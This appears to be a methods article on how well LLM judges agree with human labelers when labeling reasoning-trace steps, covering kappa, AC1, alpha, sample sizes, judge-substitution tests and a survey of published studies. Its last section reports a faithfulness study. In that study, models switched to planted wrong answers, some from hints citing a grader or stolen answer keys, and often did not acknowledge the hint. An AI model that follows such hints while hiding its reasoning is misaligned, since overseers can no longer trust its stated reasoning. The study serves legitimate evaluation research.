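| People's total | 12.2 | 25.6 | 7.2 | 21.8 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 6.0 | 99.8 |

The cells on the diagonal, where both gave the same label, add up to 80.5, so raw agreement is 0.805. For chance agreement, multiply each of the people's totals by the judge's total for the same category and add the products:

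$$p_e = 0.122\cdot0.122 + 0.256\cdot0.176 + 0.072\cdot0.068 + 0.218\cdot0.177 + 0.067\cdot0.096 + 0.203\cdot0.284 + 0.060\cdot0.075 = 0.172$$

Kappa is then (0.805 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172) = 0.764, the value Li and colleagues report. Krippendorff's alpha for the same table is 0.76, and AC1 is 0.77.

The judge's errors go mostly in one direction, which the figures above don't show. The judge labels 28.4% of sentences as verify, people label 20.3% as verify, and both give that label to 18.5%. Precision, the share of the judge's positive labels that are right, is therefore 18.5 / 28.4 = 0.65 for verify. Recall, the share of true cases that the judge finds, is 18.5 / 20.3 = 0.91. The judge labels 17.6% of sentences as analyze, compared with 25.6% for people, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.65. About half of the disagreements are sentences that the judge labels verify and people label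 something else.

A researcher who relied on this judge would therefore overstate the amount of checking in R1's traces by 40%, unless they corrected the figure with a human-labeled sample. Kappa does not measure this bias, because it counts a disagreement the same whether or not another one offsets it.

Li and colleagues also trained BERT, an older and far smaller language model, on the other 70% of the sentences. BERT makes more mistakes than GPT-4.1 and has a lower kappa (0.671), but its mistakes mostly cancel out in the totals. It labels 19.4% of the sentences as verify, where people label 18.4%, and none of its seven totals is off by more than 3.5 percentage points. BERT would therefore be the better labeler for estimating how much of a trace is checking. Its precision on verify is also slightly higher than GPT-4.1's, at 0.70, although its recall is only 0.74.

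Both comparisons are supposed to use the same sentences, so the share that human coders labeled "verify" should be the same in each. It is 20.3% in GPT-4.1's table and 18.4% in BERT's. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so the two models may not have labeled exactly the same sentences.

GPT-4.1's accuracy was 0.805 on this subset and 0.681 on the full data, an unexplained gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. If Li and colleagues drew the test sentences at random, the subset's accuracy should fall within about 2.5 percentage points of the overall figure 95% of the time, but the gap is 12 points. Drawing whole responses rather than individual sentences would allow larger differences, but 12 points would still be a lot. With the same category totals, an accuracy of 0.681 would mean a kappa of about 0.61.

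### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually judge whether figures like 0.764 and 0.61 are good enough by using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement up to 0.20 is slight, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Both of GPT-4.1's figures are therefore substantial.

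Landis and Koch's scale for kappa has no basis in data or theory. They wanted consistent names for discussing one example, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". In that example, two neurologists sorted the same patient records into four grades by how certain they were of multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of the 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of 0.208 and falls between the ranges for "slight" and "fair".

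Like GPT-4.1 and the human labelers, the two neurologists differed in how often they used each grade. The neurologist from Winnipeg called 84 of those 149 cases certain, and the one from New Orleans called 44. Landis and Koch ran one test of whether the two used the grades equally often and another of whether they agreed on individual patients. Researchers who use their scale would benefit from running the first test too.

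Krippendorff's own limits are stricter. In his 2004 textbook, quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, he writes that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800 and that 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit" for tentative conclusions. By these limits, the 0.764 supports only tentative conclusions, and the 0.61 is too low even for those.

These limits are also conventions. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the labels will be used. It prints Landis and Koch's scale beside a 1991 version by the statistician Douglas Altman, who calls the range from 0.61 to 0.80 "good" instead of "substantial". Neither word helps a researcher decide whether a finding would hold despite the labeling errors. A claim that one model backtracks five times as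 often as another can hold despite much more labeling error than a claim that it backtracks 10% more often.

### Rare categories

Suppose people find 20 cases of backtracking in 1,000 sentences. The judge also flags 20, and 13 of them are right, so it has made 7 false flags and missed 7 real cases. Neither the people nor the judge flagged the other 973 sentences. Raw agreement is (13 + 973) / 1,000 = 98.6%. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.986 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.64.

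A second judge never flags anything.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.65 | No flags |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0 |

Raw agreement hardly distinguishes a useful judge from a useless one. Kappa does, but calling the agreement "substantial" overstates the judge's reliability when 7 of the 20 sentences it flags are not backtracking. A steering vector built from those 20 sentences would average in the activations of the 7 mislabeled ones.

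Like raw agreement, a kappa for the whole codebook can hide a judge's failure on a rare category. If backtracking makes up 2% of the steps, a judge that misses all of it loses at most two percentage points of agreement, and the overall kappa changes little. Calculating both figures separately for each category, treating every step as either in the category or not, exposes such failures.

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is a fair measure of agreement when one category is rare. Suppose a judge finds 90% of backtracking steps and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of all steps are backtracking, it agrees with people 92.5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.85. If only 2% are backtracking, agreement rises to 94.9%, but kappa falls to 0.40. Critics call this a paradox because kappa falls even though the judge distinguishes the two kinds of step just as well and agrees with people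 more often.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. His chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* takes kappa apart to show how each component affects the result. The component that causes the trouble here is chance agreement. With 2% backtracking, kappa's formula assumes that labelers would agree on about 92% of steps by luck, as if they might be guessing on every one. AC1 assumes that they guess only on the hard ones. For *K* categories, with $\pi_k$ the average of the two labelers' shares for category *k*, it replaces $p_e$ with

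$$p_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is small when one category dominates. For the judge in the example, AC1 is 0.85 when half the steps are backtracking and 0.94 when 2% are.

Defenders of kappa can argue that it falls when the judge's flags become less reliable. The judge flags 90% of backtracking steps and 5% of other steps. When half the steps are backtracking, 95% of its flags are right. When only 2% are, 27% of its flags are right, because the false flags outnumber the correct ones. Anyone who uses the flags then has worse data, and the lower kappa reflects that. Defenders can also cite Krippendorff, who treats a coefficient of zero as a sign that observers cannot distinguish among the units. A sample in which almost every step is of one kind contains little evidence that observers can.

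For interpretability work, kappa's defenders have the better case. Researchers want to find the backtracking steps, and a judge that finds none of them still gets an AC1 of 0.98. Kappa is also easier to interpret when a category is rare, because it is then almost equal to F1, which leaves out the steps that neither labeler flagged. For the first judge, F1 is 0.65 and kappa is 0.64. F1 is also useful when those steps can't be counted, as with boundaries in running text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.87 for a rule-based program that divides traces into steps, compared with traces that people had marked. No single coefficient can replace the four counts of hits, false flags, misses and steps that neither labeler flagged, and a study that reports these counts lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

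### How uncertain the figure is

All of these statistics are estimates from a sample. A rough standard error for kappa, which treats chance agreement as known, is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of steps, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. If GPT-4.1's 0.764 came from only 80 sentences, the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.87. A researcher with that result couldn't tell whether the judge falls short of Krippendorff's lower limit or clears the higher one. With 926 sentences, which is 30% of the labeled data, it runs from 0.73 to 0.80.

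Rare categories need a much larger sample. In the example with 20 backtracking sentences among 1,000, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.46 to 0.83, and a random sample of 80 sentences has a one-in-five chance of containing no backtracking. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a program that content analysts use, suggests coding enough material that each code would produce at least five agreements by chance. A category that makes up 20% of the steps would need 125 steps (0.2 × 0.2 × 125 = 5), and one that makes up 2% would need 12,500.

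The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true of steps from one trace. They concern the same problem and often repeat the same phrases, so a judge that mislabels "Let me calculate that:" once will probably mislabel it every time. A judge that misses the point where a model starts checking its answer may also mislabel the next five sentences.

Survey statisticians describe the loss with a design effect:

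$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of steps per trace and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same trace. If the 80 sentences come from four traces of 20 each and the correlation is only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the sentences provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. The interval around 0.764 widens to between 0.59 and 0.94.

So it is better to label a few steps from each of many traces than many steps from a few, even though the labelers then have more context to read. The confidence interval for kappa should come from resampling whole traces, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws traces at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculates kappa, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This method needs no estimate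 of $\rho$, but it is unreliable with only a handful of traces.

### Whether the judge can stand in for a person

Even an exact kappa between a judge and people is hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.57 would be poor if people reached 0.9 with each other, but it matches the agreement between the two people who labeled most of Huang and colleagues' coding traces. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test of whether the judge represents a group of human labelers about as well as a member of the group does.

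The test needs at least three people to label the same set of steps, usually 50 to 100. It sets one person aside and checks, for each step, whether that person or the judge better matches the others' labels. Suppose Ana and Ben label "Let me verify: 7 × 12 = 84" as checking, Carl labels it as computing, and the judge labels it as checking. With Carl set aside, the judge matches both of the others and Carl matches neither, so the judge wins. With Ana set aside, Ana and the judge each match Ben but not Carl, so they tie, which counts in favor of both.

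For each person *j*, this gives two shares. $\rho_j^f$ is the share of steps on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats person *j* if a paired t-test shows that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge because it is much cheaper than human coders. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the human coders after a correction for multiple tests.

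The result can depend on the margin. Suppose that on 100 steps the judge does better than Ana on 10, Ana does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.85 and Ana's is 0.90. With a margin of 0.2, the judge counts as beating Ana (t = −3.0, p = 0.002), but with a margin of 0.1 it doesn't (t = −1.0, p = 0.16). When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on their ten datasets, nearly all passed at margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05. In their simulations, a judge exactly as error-prone as the human coders passed at 0.2 with fewer than 50 items but did not pass at margins below 0.1. A pass at 0.2 therefore means the judge is not much worse than a person, but doesn't show that it is better.

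The test results also depend on how well the people agree. On a dataset of word associations with 16 categories, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because pairs of people agreed just 33% of the time. On a comparison of chatbot conversations, where people agreed 66% of the time, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed, even with a more generous margin. The test should take human agreement into account, but this means that careless labelers make it easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers always to report the human agreement too.

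The standard version of the test has a serious flaw for rare behaviors, because it can pass a judge that never detects them. If 2 steps in 100 are backtracking and all the people find both, a judge that never flags anything ties with each person on 98 steps and loses on 2. The shares are 0.98 and 1.00, so the judge passes even with a margin of 0.1. A similar problem appeared in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source, where people gave the top score 89% of the time. Of the six models, only Mistral-7B gave it about as often, and it passed, though its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's across all the summary ratings. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, which is the better choice for backtracking.

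*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test based on Krippendorff's alpha. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if the data show that alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. With a human alpha of 0.57, for example, the permitted loss is 0.043. Each item needs at least three human labels, but they don't have to come from the same people, which makes it easier to spread the work over many labelers.

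This test would probably catch the judge that never flags backtracking. If the people agree perfectly, replacing one of their labels on each step with the judge's lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.49. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, but 100 steps would contain only two cases of backtracking on average, so rare behaviors need a larger sample. They also advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because the test permits a larger loss when people disagree more. In their simulations, a judge that labeled at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1.

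Current models often fail this test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The results depended most on the task. All 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. The human alpha there was 0.90, and the best model lowered it to 0.61. None of the datasets consisted of reasoning traces, so a researcher who uses a model to label reasoning steps has to run the test on those labels.

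A judge that passes is a reasonable substitute for one more person in a group, but most studies use it for every label. When several people share the work, their different labeling habits partly cancel out. If a single judge favors the "verify" label, as GPT-4.1 did, that bias affects every trace.

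## How closely judges match people in published studies

Published kappas for labels on reasoning traces range from 0.23 to 0.94. Most of that spread seems to come from what the judge had to decide and how the researchers checked its labels. The choice of model matters less, except when the judge has to work out how steps depend on each other.

In the easiest task, the judge gives each trace one yes-or-no label. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models math problems, most of them unsolvable because a fact was missing or two conditions clashed. Their judge, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, decided whether each trace treated its problem as solvable. Two of the three authors also labeled 100 traces. The judge reached a kappa of 0.94 with each of them, and they reached 0.96 with each other. At 0.94, the judge disagrees with a person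 on about three traces in 100.

The judge's prompt gives rules for most hard cases. Any attempt at an answer counts as solving, however poor, and if the model changes its mind, its final position determines the label. But Xiros and colleagues also describe the label as the "dominant behavior" over the whole trace, which is a different criterion. If a model works on a solution for 3,000 tokens and gives up in the last sentence, its dominant behavior is solving, but its final position is "unsolvable". A kappa of 0.94 doesn't show which criterion the labels follow.

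In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash list every backtracking step in a reasoning trace, and two people checked 60 traces. The kappa between the judge and the people was 0.712 for whether a trace contained any backtracking, but only 0.234 for how many backtracking steps it contained. The people also found counting hard, because four new approaches suggested in a row could count as four backtracks, one or none.

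Kappa is a harsh measure for counts because it treats four against five as no better than zero against twenty. Roytburg and colleagues therefore relied on rank correlation, which measures whether the judge and the people order the traces the same way from least to most backtracking. It was 0.717 overall, compared with 0.91 between the two people on the 20 traces they both labeled. None of these figures measures whether the judge flagged the right steps. If the judge flags steps 12 and 30 and a person flags steps 45 and 61, they agree that the trace contains two cases of backtracking but disagree about where they are. The 0.712 is therefore no evidence that activations collected at the flagged steps come from backtracking.

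### Labels for individual steps

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) reports the highest agreement on individual steps. Bloom's taxonomy is a scheme from education research with six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Llama 3.3 70B divided each trace into steps and assigned a level to each. Two people then labeled 1,633 of these steps from 100 samples. The judge's kappa was 0.917 with one person and 0.913 with the other, slightly higher than the 0.893 between the two people.

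These figures are high for such abstract categories, perhaps partly because of how the judge divided the text. It was supposed to start a new step wherever the kind of thinking changed, and people then labeled the resulting steps. There should therefore be fewer steps with two functions, which cause many disagreements when people label sentences. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues scored only the labels, though one of them inspected the boundaries by eye in 50 samples. The scheme also had only five levels in practice, since "creating" made up less than 1% of every model's steps.

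In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) also let the judges set the span boundaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro divided coding traces into spans and assigned each to one of eight actions, such as solution design, implementation planning or code construction. The prompt included priority rules for ambiguous cases. Two people relabeled a random subset of traces, and their labels agreed with the models' at a kappa of 0.816. That figure is hard to assess because two people and two models form several pairs, and Yin and colleagues don't explain how they combined these into a single kappa or give the size of the subset alongside it.

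Agreement was lower for Jeong and colleagues, who also used eight categories. Three people from a group of seven labeled each of their 84 spans. All three agreed on 50 spans, at least two agreed on 81, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.666. GPT-5 matched the majority on 64 of the 84 (76.2%), with a kappa of 0.715. This counts the three spans without a majority as misses; leaving them out raises the match to 79%. A majority of three filters out individual mistakes, so anyone would tend to agree more with the majority than with one other person. The judge's higher kappa therefore doesn't mean that it was more reliable than the people.

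*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* reports by far the largest comparison and introduces the ThinkARM labeling framework. ThinkARM has the seven categories that Li and colleagues used for R1's traces, plus "answer" for sentences that state a solution. People labeled all 7,067 sentences that 15 models wrote on nine problems. Each judge received a guidebook, the problem and the earlier sentences with their labels, and had to justify each new label. GPT-5 matched the human label on 86.3% of the sentences (kappa 0.83), GPT-4.1 on 86.1% (0.83), Gemini 2.5 Flash on 82.9% (0.79) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80.9% (0.76). GPT-5 did slightly better on answers from ordinary models (89.3%) than on traces from reasoning models (86.0%).

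The figure of 7,067 is probably a mistake. The published tables of matches and mismatches add up to 7,799 sentences for every judge, and the reported accuracies fit that total. For example, GPT-5's 6,733 matches out of 7,799 give its reported accuracy of 86.3%.

### Links between steps

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels both the type of each reasoning step and its links to earlier steps. The scheme has eight step types and 14 kinds of link, such as one step following from another, carrying out its plan, starting to verify it or contradicting it. Four authors labeled 31 traces, two people to each trace, using steps that one of them had marked beforehand. Before any discussion, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.885 for step types and 0.919 for links.

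The judges did well on types and much worse on links. The best judge for types, Gemini 3 Flash, had an F1 of 0.865 and an alpha of 0.820. The best for links, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.646 and an alpha of 0.677.

Labeling links is harder than labeling types, partly because the judge must find the few pairs of steps that are linked. A trace of 100 steps contains 4,950 pairs, but only 130 to 200 would be linked at the average of 1.3 to 2.0 links per step that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found. Mistakes about types can also cause mistakes about links. If the judge mistakes a plan for a piece of reasoning, it will probably label the link to the next step "infer" instead of "execute". The human annotators faced the same search but agreed on links even more than on types, so vague definitions can't be the main cause of the judge's low score. However, all four annotators had helped design the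 scheme, and outsiders with only the written guide might have agreed less.

In Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*, the judges gave grades instead of categories. Language models planned a series of experiments to try to identify the mechanism of a simulated chemical reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then graded each reasoning trace 0, 1 or 2 on four skills: updating beliefs, telling hypotheses apart, designing an experiment that separates them, and predicting its outcome.

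| Study | Judge | Categories | Unit | Human sample | Who labeled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiros and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | Trace | 100 traces | Two authors | Kappa 0.94 with each |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | Span cut by the judge | 1,633 steps from 100 samples | One author, one person the authors trained | Kappa 0.917 and 0.913 |
| ThinkARM | GPT-5 | 8 | Sentence | 7,067 sentences (as stated) on nine problems | People, number not given | 86.3%, kappa 0.83 |
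| ThinkARM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Sentence | The same | The same | 80.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Lee, Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | Sentence or part of one | 31 traces | Four authors, two per trace | F1 0.865, alpha 0.820 |
| Lee, Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 kinds of link | Pair of steps | The same | The same | F1 0.646, alpha 0.677 |
| Yin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Span cut by the judges | Random subset of traces | Two people | Kappa 0.816 |
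| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5 | 8 | Span cut by the judge | 84 spans | Seven people, three of them authors; three per span | 76.2%, kappa 0.715 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, or a count | Trace | 60 traces | Two people | Kappa 0.712 for any backtracking, 0.234 for the count |
| Kuroki and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Grades 0 to 2 | Trace | 60 traces, two of the four skills | Two researchers with chemistry expertise | Clearer support for predictions than for experiment design |

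### What goes with high agreement

The studies in the table differ in nearly every respect, so comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies. The clearest comparison is from Roytburg and colleagues, who kept the judge, the people and the traces the same. Asking how many times a trace backtracked, instead of whether it backtracked at all, lowered kappa from 0.712 to 0.234. A trace-level label can be correct despite many step-level errors, since a judge that finds only one of nine backtracks still answers the yes-or-no question correctly.

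Agreement seems to depend more on how similar the categories are than on how many there are. Four results in the table come from judges that sorted steps into eight categories and that researchers went on to use. The kappas or alphas for these results range from 0.715 to 0.83. Jeong and colleagues separate deduction, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic computation, so rewriting x + y = 10 as y = 10 − x falls in one category and working out 10 − 3 = 7 falls in another. A span that solves an equation will often do both. In ThinkARM, both would normally be labeled "implement".

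A researcher can estimate how much two similar categories lower agreement by merging them after labeling. GPT-5 and the people disagreed on 240 ThinkARM sentences only because one chose "analyze" and the other "implement". Merging those two categories would raise agreement from 86.3% to 89.4%. Merging is worthwhile if the finding doesn't depend on the distinction between them.

Judges don't always agree better with people on larger units. Li and colleagues' judges did worse on paragraphs than on sentences until they had a guidebook, because the paragraph labels followed less obvious rules. Agreement on sentences is also hard to compare with agreement on spans the judge marks itself, because a sentence splitter sets the boundaries in advance.

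A stronger model is not always a better judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in ThinkARM, and Llama 3.3 70B has the two highest kappas in the table. Capability made more difference for links than for step types. Across the five judges that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues tested, F1 ranged from 0.792 to 0.865 for step types, but from 0.425 (GPT-5-mini) to 0.646 for links. Models newer than those five may have closed some of the remaining gap with people.

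### Boundaries that fail repeatedly

ThinkARM's full tables show which categories each judge misses. The percentages below are each judge's recall.

| Human label | Sentences | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 416 | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| Implement | 2,666 | 95% | 92% | 91% |
| Explore | 654 | 91% | 79% | 70% |
| Read | 289 | 90% | 95% | 74% |
| Verify | 1,148 | 87% | 68% | 80% |
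| Plan | 774 | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Analyze | 1,407 | 73% | 87% | 81% |
| Monitor | 445 | 72% | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5 most often confuses analyzing with computing. It labeled 225 sentences "implement" that people had labeled "analyze", and made the opposite mistake only 15 times. The ThinkARM team note that these 225 are only 3.2% of all sentences, and they consider the labels reliable enough for their analyses. But the 225 are 16% of the sentences people labeled "analyze". Because GPT-5 also put a smaller number of "analyze" sentences in other categories, it labels 21% fewer sentences "analyze" than people do.

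The guidebook is partly at fault because it contradicts itself. One note assigns sentences like "Let's denote..." to "analyze" because they introduce a variable, but the entry for "implement" covers setting up basic notation and lists "Let's denote x=10..." as a typical phrase. Li and colleagues' guidebook had a contradiction at the same boundary, over whether finding a slope is analysis or calculation.

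GPT-5 also confused checking with computing, labeling 89 "verify" sentences as "implement" and 86 "implement" sentences as "verify". These errors nearly cancel in the total count for each label, but they don't cancel in a steering vector computed from the labeled sentences.

GPT-4.1 has almost the same kappa as GPT-5, but errs differently on verification. People labeled 1,148 sentences "verify", while GPT-4.1 labeled 855 (26% fewer) and GPT-5 labeled 1,249 (9% more). On Li and colleagues' test subset, however, GPT-4.1 used the label 40% more often than people did. The two studies used different problems and guidebooks, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the bias, but a correction measured in one study evidently can't be applied to another.

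Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labeled only about half of the 445 "monitor" sentences, which are short interjections such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and labeled 133 of them "verify". Sentences under either label can signal doubt. The guidebook puts "Hold on." under "monitor" and "Did I make a mistake?", which refers to the work itself, under "verify".

The last recurring disagreement is over the boundary between planning and reasoning. *ReasoningFlow* reports that two of its authors disagreed about a sentence that begins "Given that Z is the midpoint" and then proposes using the midpoint formula. One labeled it reasoning and the other planning, and both labels are fair because the sentence draws a conclusion about what to do next. Under the same scheme, Gemini 3.1 Pro often mislabeled recalled facts, reflections and conclusions as reasoning.

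### How far the checks can be trusted

Authors did at least part of the human labeling in four of the studies in the table. This is practical because they know the categories best, but they also know what they meant by each definition, including whatever the codebook leaves out. An author who has refined the judge's prompt by reading its output may also have come to label steps more as the judge does. Kuroki and colleagues took more care with their main check. Two independent researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60 traces without knowing which model had written each one, how the judges had scored it or why.

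Those two graded only experiment design and prediction. Kuroki and colleagues picked these skills because the judges' scores for them varied most between models and correlated with success at the task. For belief updating and telling hypotheses apart, the authors compared the judges' scores only with their own grades on 30 traces.

Most of the samples are small. Jeong and colleagues' 76.2% comes from 84 spans and has a 95% interval of roughly 67 to 85%. Roytburg and colleagues' kappa of 0.712 comes from 60 traces. Its interval is 0.53 to 0.89 if half of the traces contain backtracking, and wider if the split is less even. ThinkARM has thousands of sentences, but they all concern nine problems, so a type of sentence that the judge mislabels on one problem may recur in the solutions of all 15 models.

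How researchers draw the sample also affects what the figure means. Jeong and colleagues took up to 12 spans for each label that GPT-5 had assigned. Their 76.2% is therefore close to an average precision over the eight labels, and it doesn't measure how many deductions GPT-5 had labeled as something else. The sample also gives each label about the same weight, although in the traces of Qwen3-8B, one of their models, arithmetic computation was more than ten times as common as decomposition.

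The judges' scores in *ReasoningFlow* would probably be somewhat lower on new traces, because the test data may have helped the judges. The four authors discussed their disagreements on the 31 traces and added the results to the guidelines and examples in the judge's prompt. They then compared five judges on the same traces and reported the best.

People who edit a judge's labels tend to agree with it more than people who label from scratch. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues report figures for both procedures. After they ran the judges on 1,260 traces, one person reviewed 30 of the traces and corrected any labels that seemed wrong.

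| | Independent human labels | Judge's labels after human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Step types (F1) | 0.865 | 0.909 |
| Links (F1) | 0.646 | 0.869 |

Agreement can be higher when people edit the judge's labels than when they label from scratch, even if the judge is the same. Suppose 20% of steps have two defensible labels and the judge labels all the others correctly. Someone labeling from scratch will choose the other defensible label for about half of that 20%, so agreement is about 90%. An editor has no reason to change a defensible label, so agreement is 100%. Editors can also overlook links the judge omitted, because they have to search the earlier steps to find them, while a wrong link is visible on the page. This may be why the gap is so much larger for links.

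The comparison is only suggestive because the two samples differ. The 31 independently labeled traces all came from one reasoning model working on math, physics and chemistry. The 30 edited traces were split evenly between competition math, science questions and debate topics, and they came from a pool that included two ordinary models. Those models' traces can be far simpler. One averaged 29 steps on the debate topics, while a reasoning model averaged 456 on the math problems. Some of the gap may exist because the edited traces were easier.

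Lee, Agarwal and colleagues call the edited figures "acceptability judgments" and expect that labeling from scratch would give lower figures. Acceptability is a reasonable standard if a study only needs labels that a careful reader wouldn't reject. It is too weak to support a claim that two models differ in how much they plan, because the judge's choice between two acceptable labels could produce the difference.

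### Good averages from poor labels

Kuroki and colleagues average the judges' grades over 120 traces for each of ten models and compare the averages. Judges can agree closely with people on such averages even when they agree poorly on single traces.

Suppose that each grade is a model's typical level plus scatter, and that the scatter in the judge's grades is unrelated to the scatter in the people's. Let *B* be the variance between the models' typical levels and *W* the variance of the scatter, the same for judge and people. The correlation between judge and people is then

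$$r_{\text{trace}} = \frac{B}{B+W}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = \frac{B}{B+W/n}$$

for single traces and for averages over *n* traces per model. With *B* = 0.09 and *W* = 0.36, the correlation is only 0.20 for single traces, but 0.97 for averages over 120. In a sample with six traces per model, which is what the two chemistry researchers graded, it would be 0.60. A check of that size can therefore give a mediocre result even if the full averages are sound, and the weaker evidence for experiment design may partly reflect this.

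Averaging removes only errors that vary at random from trace to trace. If a judge gives higher grades to a confident style and one model writes more confidently than the others, that model's average will be too high no matter how many traces go into it.

Data from Roytburg and colleagues show both effects. They ran three Gemini models as backtracking judges on all of their traces and compared each judge with the consensus of the other two. On law-school admission questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank correlation with that consensus was 0.63 for single traces but 0.92 for the ranking of the 12 models. On math problems, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.71. Each of the 12 models had about 5,000 math traces, so random errors should have nearly disappeared from the averages. The remaining disagreement must be mostly systematic, with Gemini 3.1 Pro finding relatively more backtracking than the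 other judges in some models and relatively less in others.

Agreement on model-level averages is the right evidence for ranking models. Steering vectors and probes depend on the labels of individual steps, so researchers who build them need the step-level agreement figure, even when the model-level figure is 0.92.

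## How labels change with the judge, the prompt and the model being studied

An agreement figure applies only to the judge, prompt and traces used to measure it, as GPT-4.1's opposite biases on "verify" showed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much a result changes when only the labeling method is changed.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first as written and then with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young used five types of hint:

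- sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes the answer is B
- consistency: the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation
- metadata: a tag in the question lists B as the answer key
- grader: the automatic grading system expects B
- unethical: unauthorized access to the answer key has revealed B

The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Three classifiers labeled the reasoning trace from each case, as a whole, for whether it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counted any match as a yes. The second, the pipeline, used the same patterns but sent every trace without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third used only Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every trace.

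The patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of the traces, the pipeline in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%. The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet for each type of hint.

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline: yes | Sonnet: yes | Kappa | Yes from pipeline only | Yes from Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
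| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 | 2,046 | 722 |

For grader hints, the pipeline and Sonnet disagree on 543 of the 2,829 traces, almost one in five. Most of these disagreements cancel out, so the two rates are only 2.9 percentage points apart. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints, which is true of the rate but not of the labels on individual traces.

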